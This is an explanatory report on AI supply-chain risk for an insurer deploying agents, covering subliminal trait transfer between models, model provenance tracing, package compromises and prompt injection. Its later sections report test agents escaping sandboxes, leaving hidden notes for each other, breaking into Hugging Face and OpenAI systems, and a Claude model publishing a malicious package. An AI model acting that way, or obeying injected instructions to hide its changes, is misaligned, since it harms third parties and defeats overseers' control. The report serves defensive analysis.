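| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But the effect between unrelated models is small, and the table overstates it because the last column leaves out all the students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that had damaged the student's general language ability. A few unrelated pairs showed large jumps, of up to 61 points, so a developer can't assume that a different starting point prevents the effect.

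Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote its own text and was trained to bring its next-word probabilities closer to the teacher's. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This finding looks much more serious because developers increasingly use the method in post-training. The teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear", even where the text never mentions bears. When the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Part of the transfer between models therefore came through an ordinary signal, the probabilities of animal names, which a text filter doesn't inspect.

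A second disagreement concerns training methods. Blank and colleagues found no transfer when training adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on set, or when it used the simplest optimisation method. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia under both conditions at once. They needed a much higher learning rate, meaning larger weight updates, so the earlier failures may have come from the settings. The two studies also used different models, so the question remains open.

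The evidence so far fits the view that shared ancestry makes transfer much stronger but isn't required for it. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the update starts with that model's weights, so the strong effect is possible. A new generation usually starts from random weights, so the old model's outputs could affect it only weakly, at least through data as simple as numbers. Ordinary prose may transmit more. Tang and colleagues cite two papers in which preferences passed between model families through text that researchers had filtered.

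### Models that don't learn the trait

The effect also varies widely between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. Qwen showed the strongest effect. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. Gemma showed a smaller effect, and Ministral showed almost none for any kind of trait. Even in Qwen, students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the control to name those animals.

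Preferences transferred more weakly when chess moves replaced the numbers. Shorter numbers surprisingly transferred them more strongly. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

The training sometimes visibly damaged the model. After Qwen trained on a biased teacher's numbers, only about half of its replies about favourite animals were proper answers, down from 99%. Anyone who read a few dozen of them would have known that something was wrong.

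Ministral's apparent immunity is encouraging but may not hold under a different training method. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that small changes to the training method produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it. One of these changes was adding meaningless tokens to the student's instructions.

The same paper presents SALVE, a method for inspecting data that searches for the written instruction that would best predict a dataset. Given only a teacher's numbers and the base model, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with seven for the best existing method. It worked even on some datasets that hadn't changed the student. A teacher's bias can therefore be detected in its data, though not by reading it. SALVE was less reliable when the bias came from a steering vector instead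 of an instruction, and there may be no short instruction to recover if a teacher became misaligned through training.

### Thompson's compiler

Software engineers have known about a version of this problem for decades. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to hide malicious code in a compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into a binary that a computer can run. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password to the compiled version. This change alone would not have stayed hidden for long, because anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen it.

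Compilers are often written in their own language, so an old compiler builds the new one. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source, and the altered binary would reinsert them each time somebody used it to build a new compiler. The login program would still accept the secret password, although no trace of the trap remained in any source code.

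Inspecting a program's source code isn't enough, because the tool that processes the code also shapes the program. Likewise, inspecting an AI model's training code and data isn't enough if the developer overlooks which model wrote them. Ordinary software has already been compromised through its tools. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a programmer's blog post on wiert.me, points to malware that spread through the Delphi programming tools in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

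The comparison is inexact, and most of the differences favor the defender. Thompson's cleaned-up source code contains no trace of the trap, whereas a teacher's numbers do contain the signal, which is why SALVE can find it. His trap also copies itself perfectly, while a trait weakens as it passes from teacher to student. Betley and colleagues measured about 50% misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, and the student that trained on such a model's numbers gave about 10%. If every generation lost the same proportion, the next would give about 2%. Nobody knows whether the loss is that regular, and Cloud and colleagues tested only one generation. Finally, a compiler determines nearly everything about the program it builds, while a student is also shaped by web pages, human examples and the developer's later safety training.

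Engineers can check for Thompson's attack with a method called diverse double-compiling. They build the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the same source again. If the suspect binary was built faithfully from that source and the process is repeatable, the final product should match it bit for bit. Models are harder to check because students trained by different teachers will have different weights even if neither teacher is compromised. A developer can only compare how the two students behave, using tests that may miss a hidden problem.

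### Could a misaligned model pass on its aims?

The claim that a model could pass its aims to its successor is often made about a model acting on purpose, but in the experiments the transfer was accidental. The teacher models simply answered the prompts they received. Cloud and colleagues showed that bad behaviour can pass from one model to another version of the same model through data that looks clean. They did not show a transfer of aims, because the students only gave scattered harmful answers to eight questions, and nobody tested whether they pursued any goal across different tasks. Similarly, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student trained on the outputs of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired a preference for owls or just the concept of an owl, and the usual tests don't distinguish between the two.

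The same paper cites evidence that backdoors can transfer this way. This is more worrying for control than odd answers are, because a student with an inherited backdoor could pass every test that lacks the trigger. Testing for the teacher's known faults isn't enough either, because a student sometimes acquires a related trait instead of the teacher's own, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

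Passing on aims deliberately would be much harder, because the model would need a lasting aim, some knowledge that its outputs will train a successor, and a way to work out which outputs would have the desired effect. Tampering with code seems easier. An agent that maintains training software could drop the examples that teach a new model to accept shutdown, or change how a grader scores them. This possibility is inferred from the access such agents have. Reviewers could at least read the changed code, but Anthropic warns that human review could become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and a Claude reviewer may not object to a change that another copy of Claude assessed as reasonable.

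Subliminal learning is therefore strong evidence for premise 2, the unnoticed spread of flaws, when teacher and student are closely related models. It provides little evidence for premise 3, because the experiments measured favourite animals, truthfulness and answers to provocative questions, but not whether a student stops when told to.

When a new version of a model misbehaves, the natural response is to return to the previous one. If the previous version helped train the new one, the insurer would be going back to the probable source of the fault. A monitor that the vendor fine-tuned from the same base model on the same synthetic data could have inherited the same fault.

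This reasoning is weaker if the vendor takes its 10,000 coding solutions from a model in an unrelated family, because the strong form of subliminal learning would probably disappear. The new teacher might have visible faults of its own, however, and might be worse at insurance code. Training one student on each of two unrelated teachers' solutions, then comparing the students, would show whether a strange behaviour comes from one of the teachers.

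Independent data, such as human-written examples or solutions from an ordinary program that can't have preferences, carries no signal from the old model. Mixing it in should dilute whatever signal remains, but nobody has established a safe proportion. Souly and colleagues' results on planted documents suggest that even a small share of data from the old model may not be harmless. The vendor could also keep a set of shutdown tests that people wrote and an ordinary program scores, so that no model is involved in testing its successor.

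These precautions cost money, and the vendor can't even choose an unrelated teacher unless it knows where both models came from.

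## Model provenance: what is inherited and what can be traced

A buyer who asks where a model came from may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Is this the file that its maker released?
2. What did the maker build it from?
3. How does it behave?

Model provenance is the evidence used to answer these questions. The insurer cares most about the third question, but suppliers find the first by far the easiest to answer, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others.

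A vendor that downloads a base model can confirm that nobody has altered the file since its release, but the developer may still have trained the model on poisoned web pages. Even with a full list of the training data and parent models, nobody could reliably predict the model's behaviour. Passing every test reveals little about a model's ancestry and doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers never entered. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes signed records of how a developer made a model, but explicitly leaves the quality of the model's behaviour to other papers.

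### Family trees

Developers rarely build an open-weight model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing one, attach an adapter (a small trainable add-on), or merge several by combining their weights. They can also quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that it runs on a cheaper machine. Many upload the result to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, where others build on it in turn.

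*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and mapped their recorded parentage. In one small family, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, of which 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned models. Only two of the fine-tuned models had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models across five generations. Some lines in the dataset run to nearly 40 generations. Such long lines are unusual, since only about a fifth of the 191,072 models with a recorded fine-tuning parent also had a recorded grandparent.

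These trees support premise 1, that many systems share components. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research in which a small set of base architectures accounts for a vast proportion of models. However, two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights, so that proportion probably overstates how far a flaw could spread by inheritance.

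Information often gets lost when one model is derived from another. About a third of models had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses, limits and risks. Where parent and child both had one, the parent's was about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. In 15% of recorded cases, the child had a different licence from its parent, often a looser one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement, but children of Gemma models that changed licence most often switched to one without that condition. A new licence doesn't change how a model behaves, but if people drop legal terms this readily, they may well drop warnings too.

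The records still had large gaps in 2026. *TensorDex* (2026) counted 2,751,212 Hugging Face repositories in March and found no family information for 74.2% of them. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. These figures overstate the problem because some of the models are originals with no parent. But some of the existing entries are wrong because users copy them from other repositories. Researchers had to search each model's tags and then up to three other fields to reconstruct the links between models for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026).

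In the survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40% of people who publish models and 45% of people who use them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's ancestry. Only 24% of publishers and 15% of users went beyond the documentation by auditing models by hand or inspecting the weights.

Even a perfect family tree would leave out many of the models and datasets that influenced a model. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) distinguish 13 ways in which one model or dataset can influence another, such as by generating training data, filtering it, or rating answers. They traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 links, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. Their map of the OLMo 3 family alone contains 681 models, datasets and other items. They left out training code written by models because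 they saw too little evidence that it affects the new model's outputs, so the code that Claude writes at Anthropic would not appear on such a map.

### What a derived model keeps

A flaw in an ancestor model affects a descendant only if it survives the steps between them. Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' programming models. Hong and colleagues cite another experiment in which backdoors planted in Qwen and Llama models survived fine-tuning.

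Safeguards don't necessarily survive fine-tuning any better. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned just by fine-tuning it on insecure code. A vendor's fine-tuned model could therefore keep the base model's backdoor while losing some of its safety training. These experiments used different models and measures, so they can't show whether backdoors or safety training generally last longer.

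For merging, the arithmetic is informative. According to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, all the mainstream methods combine weights in a linear or nearly linear way. If B is the weights of a shared base model, and fine-tuning changed them by Δ₁ in one child and Δ₂ in another, the merged model has weights

B + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂

where α₁ and α₂ are the shares of the two children. If Δ₁ includes a backdoor and α₁ is 0.3, the merged model gets 30% of the change that created it. The formula doesn't establish whether 30% is enough to produce the behaviour, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. Safety training that only one parent received is diluted in the same way.

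Quantization rounds a model's weights, which changes all of them slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a heavily quantized copy of Mistral 7B with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score was 0.998, while Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent. By this measure, rounding moved Mistral's weights roughly three times as far as fine-tuning moved Llama 2's. Quantized models probably still work because rounding errors are scattered, whereas training pushes the weights in a consistent direction. But a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, so a developer should repeat safety tests on the quantized copy.

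Distillation can pass on a flaw without passing on any weights. Hong and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. The company had accidentally trained an initial version on hallucinated text from Claude 3, and that version repeated the hallucinations. Unlike the preferences that passed through numbers, these errors were visible in the text.

### Ways of tracing a model

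| Method | What it requires | Question it addresses | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic signing | The file and the maker's public key | Is this the maker's file? | A stolen key, or a maker who signs a bad model |
| Comparing weights | The weights of both models | What was it built from? | Rearranged weights, added layers, distillation |
| Comparing outputs | Answers from both models | What was it built from? | Deliberate evasion, and possibly heavy retraining |
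| Scanning for backdoors | Usually the weights | How does it behave? | A trigger the scanner can't reconstruct |

To sign a model, its maker computes a short code that depends on every bit of the file and signs the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged. It is practically impossible for two different files to produce the same code by accident, so failures mostly come from people. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that Hugging Face let developers sign their models but that few did, probably because managing the keys was a chore and signing slowed uploads. A maker can also sign a record of what went into the model, but the signature only shows that the record is unchanged, not that it is true.

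Comparing weights doesn't require the maker's cooperation. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads a sample of a model's weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes, and compares features such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. On its main benchmark, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%.

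None of those models had been altered to hide its ancestry, and the tool has known blind spots. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. It also mistook Nous-Hermes for a quantized copy because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little. The tool might therefore miss light retraining if someone described the result as a compressed version of the original. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student model has none of the teacher's weights.

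A similarity score also needs a baseline from unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7. This comparison makes the correlation suspicious, but it is still only statistical evidence of derivation.

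If two related models have the same flaw, it also matters which model came first. A flaw that began in the parent could be in all its other children, whereas one that began in a child may have gone no further. Most comparisons can't distinguish these cases because they give the same score in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family.

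Suppose a parent has two children, i and j. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the changes that training made to each, and let λ be the size of i's change divided by the size of j's. Measured from the parent, the directions to the two children have similarity ρ. Measured from child i, the directions to the parent and to child j have similarity

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

If the two changes are unrelated (ρ = 0) and equally large (λ = 1), the similarity is 0 measured from the parent and about 0.71 measured from a child. It is higher from a child because the routes to the other two models both begin by undoing that child's own training, so they point partly the same way. The model with the lower similarity is therefore probably the parent. This rule fails when ρ is more than half of λ, for instance when developers trained both children in nearly the same way.

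The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of comparisons in a test on 176 language models from 16 families. It was less reliable at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The researchers took the reference answers from uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face, so some may be wrong.

A customer of a hosted model can't see its weights, but can test statistically whether its outputs agree with those of a suspected parent more than an unrelated model's would. Li and colleagues ran one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, on their own set of models. It detected 91.25% of the 160 true descendants, and 99.32% of its positive results were correct. These percentages correspond to 146 descendants found and one false alarm among 2,400 pairings of a model with the wrong base.

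This test suits the insurer, which needs to know whether its agent and its monitor share a base model. If they do, premise 4 becomes more plausible, because the fallback may have the agent's flaws. A negative result would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the test missed 14 of the 160. The test is less suitable for screening the whole repository. At one false alarm per 2,400 comparisons, checking 2.75 million models against a single base would wrongly flag more than a thousand of them.

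Behavioural fingerprints also identify a model from its outputs. Some are natural quirks of the model, and others are secret prompt-and-reply pairs that its owner trained into it before release. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeat fingerprints that researchers had believed robust, so a missing fingerprint is weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

Scanning for backdoors is the only one of these methods that addresses the third question, and it is the least dependable. As in the experiments on poisoned data, a scanner may list suspected triggers without confirming any of them. Ordinary malware scanners don't detect backdoors in the weights, which consist only of numbers. They look for hostile program code packed into a model file, like the code in several malicious models from 2023 and early 2024 that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe.

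### A coding model with an undisclosed base

In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer on X, Fynn, discovered this within hours by routing the tool's network traffic through his own computer, where he saw a model name that contained "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and a co-founder acknowledged that the company should have disclosed it.

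Nobody used a tracing method to make this discovery. The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again, so with a little more care the company could have kept the base model secret for longer. A test on the outputs might have identified the base model, but only if somebody had thought to compare Composer with Kimi. Most of the descendants Li and colleagues tested were ordinary fine-tuned models, so it's unclear how well the derivation test would work after training as heavy as Cursor's.

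Cursor later named its base model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company chose the model for its coding knowledge, how well it predicted Cursor's own code, its ability to track a program's state, and how efficiently it ran. These criteria are sensible for a coding product, but none of them would reveal an inherited backdoor.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base. That figure shows how much work Cursor added, but it doesn't measure how much Composer inherited. All of Cursor's training started from Kimi's weights, and a backdoor in those weights could have partly survived the training.

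There is no sign that Composer 2 inherited anything harmful, and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. The case was therefore a failure on the second question, with no known failure on the third. It still matters for premise 4, because a customer who used Composer as an agent and Kimi as its monitor would have believed the two models were independent. Disclosure has since improved only partly. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same base, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data Cursor added as undisclosed.

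### Code that changes with the customer

DeepSeek-R1 is a large open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code the model writes, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't influence the results.

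They gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one phrase in its standing instructions that had no bearing on the task, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They tried each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person also graded.

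When the prompt included none of the 121 phrases CrowdStrike tested, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers, and with 121 phrases, a few would differ noticeably by chance. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, but doesn't report correcting for the number of phrases tested. The pattern is credible, but another team should repeat the experiment, preferably one that doesn't sell security products.

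In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website using several of the sensitive terms. The model built one with a working sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. The websites it built for a football fan club had less serious flaws. This is relevant to premise 3 because an agent that made similar mistakes in the insurer's access system could weaken the controls on itself. CrowdStrike did not test whether the model obeys a command to stop. It uses the term "intrinsic kill switch" for the model's refusals to write code for Falun Gong. The model refused in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer.

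The test results don't show whether anyone intended the behaviour, because three explanations fit them equally well. DeepSeek could have trained the model to sabotage certain customers, though CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. CrowdStrike thinks training to satisfy Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", may have given the words negative associations that spread to code, as in emergent misalignment. Or the training data may have happened to contain worse code near those words. DeepSeek's training records might show which explanation is right, as might training two otherwise identical models, one with the political material and one without.

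CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed largely the same bias, often in a more extreme form. Comparing weights would correctly identify this model as a Llama but would not reveal R1, the probable source of the bias.

### Country of origin as a guide to risk

Some buyers want to avoid all models from China. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a government can pressure every developer in its territory and buyers can't inspect the training to see the effect. Chinese models could therefore share a political bias even if they share no weights or data.

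The CrowdStrike study is weak evidence for a rule about all Chinese models. It reports detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 and two Western models but for no model from another Chinese developer, so readers can't separate the effect of the country from that of the company. Political influence isn't limited to China either. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) discusses DeepSeek alongside a model from Elon Musk's American company xAI. The clearest experiments on emergent misalignment also used American models, from OpenAI.

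It is also hard to say which country a model comes from. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model, while the distilled R1 started from American weights and was trained on a Chinese model's answers. A buyer who wanted to avoid Chinese models and checked only the vendor's address would have accepted Composer 2. Inspecting the weights could have revealed Composer 2's Chinese base, if Cursor had allowed it, but the same check would have made the distilled R1 look American.

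Origin matters more when the developer also hosts the model, because the developer can then change it overnight or read what the insurer's agent sends, and the developer's government might demand either. If the insurer runs downloaded weights on its own machines, it still inherits whatever the developer trained into the model, but the model can't change unless someone replaces the file, and the insurer can block its internet access.

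Excluding a country's models also creates risk. VentureBeat argued in March 2026 that the most capable base models with permissive licences came disproportionately from Chinese companies. Buyers who rule those models out will concentrate on fewer base models, so a flaw in one is more likely to affect many buyers at once.

A model's country of origin is more useful for deciding what to test than what to buy. For a Chinese model, politically sensitive words are an obvious first test. But the insurer could run its own coding tasks on every model it considers, including the American ones, using a few dozen different descriptions of the customer, and have a person check a sample of the results.

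## Software packages and agent tools

The insurer could know which model its agent runs on and still lose control of the agent through the software around it. That software changes often. LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models, went from version 1.82 in March 2026 to version 1.107 in October. Each release gives attackers a chance to insert malicious code, and they have done so twice with LiteLLM.

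### Packages, registries and instructions

A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can reuse. Developers publish packages on a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and anyone can install them with one command. A package that a program needs is called a dependency. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so the insurer's vendor may run LiteLLM without having chosen it. The security company SOCRadar (2026) lists several popular AI tools that depend on it, including MLflow and CrewAI. Unless the vendor has pinned the version (named one exact release), the installer usually fetches the newest release, whether or not it is safe.

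Companies often install packages in a build pipeline, an automated system that tests and publishes new code. The pipeline needs passwords and access keys to do this. Anyone who steals a publishing key can release a new version of a package under its trusted name.

Agents also depend on text. A coding agent reads a project's instruction file before it starts work. It may also load skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs, or connect to outside tools through MCP servers, which are programs that follow a common standard for linking agents to tools. The agent reads each tool's description too. An attacker who controls any of this text can attempt prompt injection, which means placing instructions where an agent will read and follow them. The text doesn't need to contain malicious code, because the agent already has permission to edit files and send data.

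NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack that combines the two kinds of dependency. A developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting in a very small program. The program used a library written by NVIDIA's testers, which replaced the project's instruction file. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and wrote a comment instructing other AI tools to leave the delay out of their summaries. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. That is fair for this attack, since the library was already running code, but less convincing for a skill that consists only of text, where there may be no suspicious code for a scanner to find.

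OX Security, which sells security tools, examined 542,207 components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious contained malicious instructions, and 16% ran code when someone installed or loaded them. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained malicious instructions and none ran code when installed or loaded. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common malicious skills are overall.

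OX also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't check the code and pinning a version is little help. Watching for changes isn't always enough either, because 82% were malicious in the first version OX saw.

### Human attacks on AI software

The attack on LiteLLM began when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their company's build pipeline ran Trivy in the same environment as LiteLLM's publishing keys. On 24 March, the attackers used those keys to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Trend Micro (2026) points out that scanners are unusually dangerous targets because they need to read almost everything in the systems they check.

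The malicious versions stole passwords and cloud keys and installed a backdoor. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the attack was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor, so the attackers' poor programming helped expose it. Dholakia and Jaff say the versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital (2026) gives the same starting time but says PyPI quarantined them almost three hours later.

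Estimates of the damage need even more care. In August, the security company CloudSEK put the potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). Another company, Hudson Rock, found an archive of 433,909 stolen files, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Only 118,829 of those files were dumps from build machines. The two totals are so close that the 434,000 "pipelines" may be files, in which case the number of separate pipelines is much lower. A third company, StepSecurity, counted 2,186 organisations (Corgea, 2026).

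LiteLLM may not have been the main route. SOCRadar found that 95% of the affected organisations were in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. On that figure, LiteLLM can explain the first exposure of only about 125 of the 2,500 organisations. Most of the damage came from the compromise of Trivy, which also led to the compromise of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM then moved to a new pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, described in its *Security Update* (2026). On 21 October that pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) has acknowledged. Customers could not have detected the problem by checking the signature. The company withdrew the version the same day.

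Two worms (self-copying malware) spread more widely. A worm that infects packages can steal publishing keys and use them to infect more packages. Mini Shai-Hulud appeared on 11 May and infected more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including one from the French AI company Mistral. SC Media (2026), summarising a roundup by the security organisation OWASP, reports that the packages had more than 518 million downloads in total. That figure measures the packages' popularity, not the number of computers infected.

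The worm affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and a limited amount of credential material got out, according to a company statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI found no sign of damage to production systems or customer data, but it replaced the certificates that identify its desktop apps as genuine, according to CyberInsider (2026). LiteLLM, which works with Mistral's models, was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never installs Mistral's package.

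The next wave, Miasma, planted malicious code in 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 of Microsoft's repositories. SC Media adds that the malware exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, so human attackers were already using these files to give malicious code more opportunities to run.

On 17 November an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package, a toolkit for building agents, to PyPI. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), they stole stored credentials and tried to obtain new ones from cloud services. The framework kept working normally, so its users had no obvious reason for suspicion. Three security companies caught the malicious versions. PyPI quarantined the first, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second. None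 of the companies explained how the attacker obtained that access. OX put the package's usual downloads at 192,534 a month, but there is no published count of the people who installed a malicious version.

These attacks are good evidence for premise 2, because trusted components carried malicious code to many customers before anyone noticed. For premise 3, they show only that attackers gained the access they would need. No one has reported a thief using the stolen keys to steer an AI agent or block its off-switch. But if the insurer's vendor had installed the Microsoft package on the machine that runs the agent, the insurer would have to assume that a stranger could log in wherever the agent can.

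### The agents that entered Hugging Face

Three disclosures in July and August 2026 described agents that attacked other people's systems during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had told them to go beyond the test. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The most serious case began on a package server. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The agents were not supposed to have free access to the internet, but they could fetch packages from an internal server that many tests shared. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for each other on this server in May, during training. They also found ways to reach the internet through the server and shared these methods in the notes.

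On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Engineers rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, which also erased the notes. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, the model repository, might hold solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had the answer their test required, but they continued because they had read a public version of the grading code that also checked how they found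 it. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and that its published packages were clean. This is probably the most important negative finding of the episode, because so many developers build on models from the site. The agents proposed a change to one of the company's private repositories, but it never reached the live product. They also replaced a trusted software image on OpenAI's server with one they had made. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it.

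The agents were still running at OpenAI after they lost access to Hugging Face. They turned to OpenAI's internal network and by 19 July had administrator control of a research cluster. Staff stopped the tests after a security alert that day, and on 20 July they linked the activity to Hugging Face. The responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July they had reported that every workload from that model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down.

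At least one agent changed course because of text alone. It had paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents running the same model read the same message board and refused to take part.

The agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test systems had increased during training, and that training had rewarded some of the probing. It thinks this may have contributed to the later intrusion, in which case the engineers' repair in early July cleaned the server but left the learned behaviour in the model's weights.

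### A published package and a rejected one

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations, one of them through PyPI. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 was searching a fictional company's network for a hidden piece of information when it found setup instructions naming a package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

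The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. As with Trivy, the attack came through a security tool. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package but could not stop the model. Anthropic learned of the attack only when it reviewed the records in July.

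Early in the run, the model wrote in its notes that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A person reading the notes as the model wrote them would have had good reason to step in.

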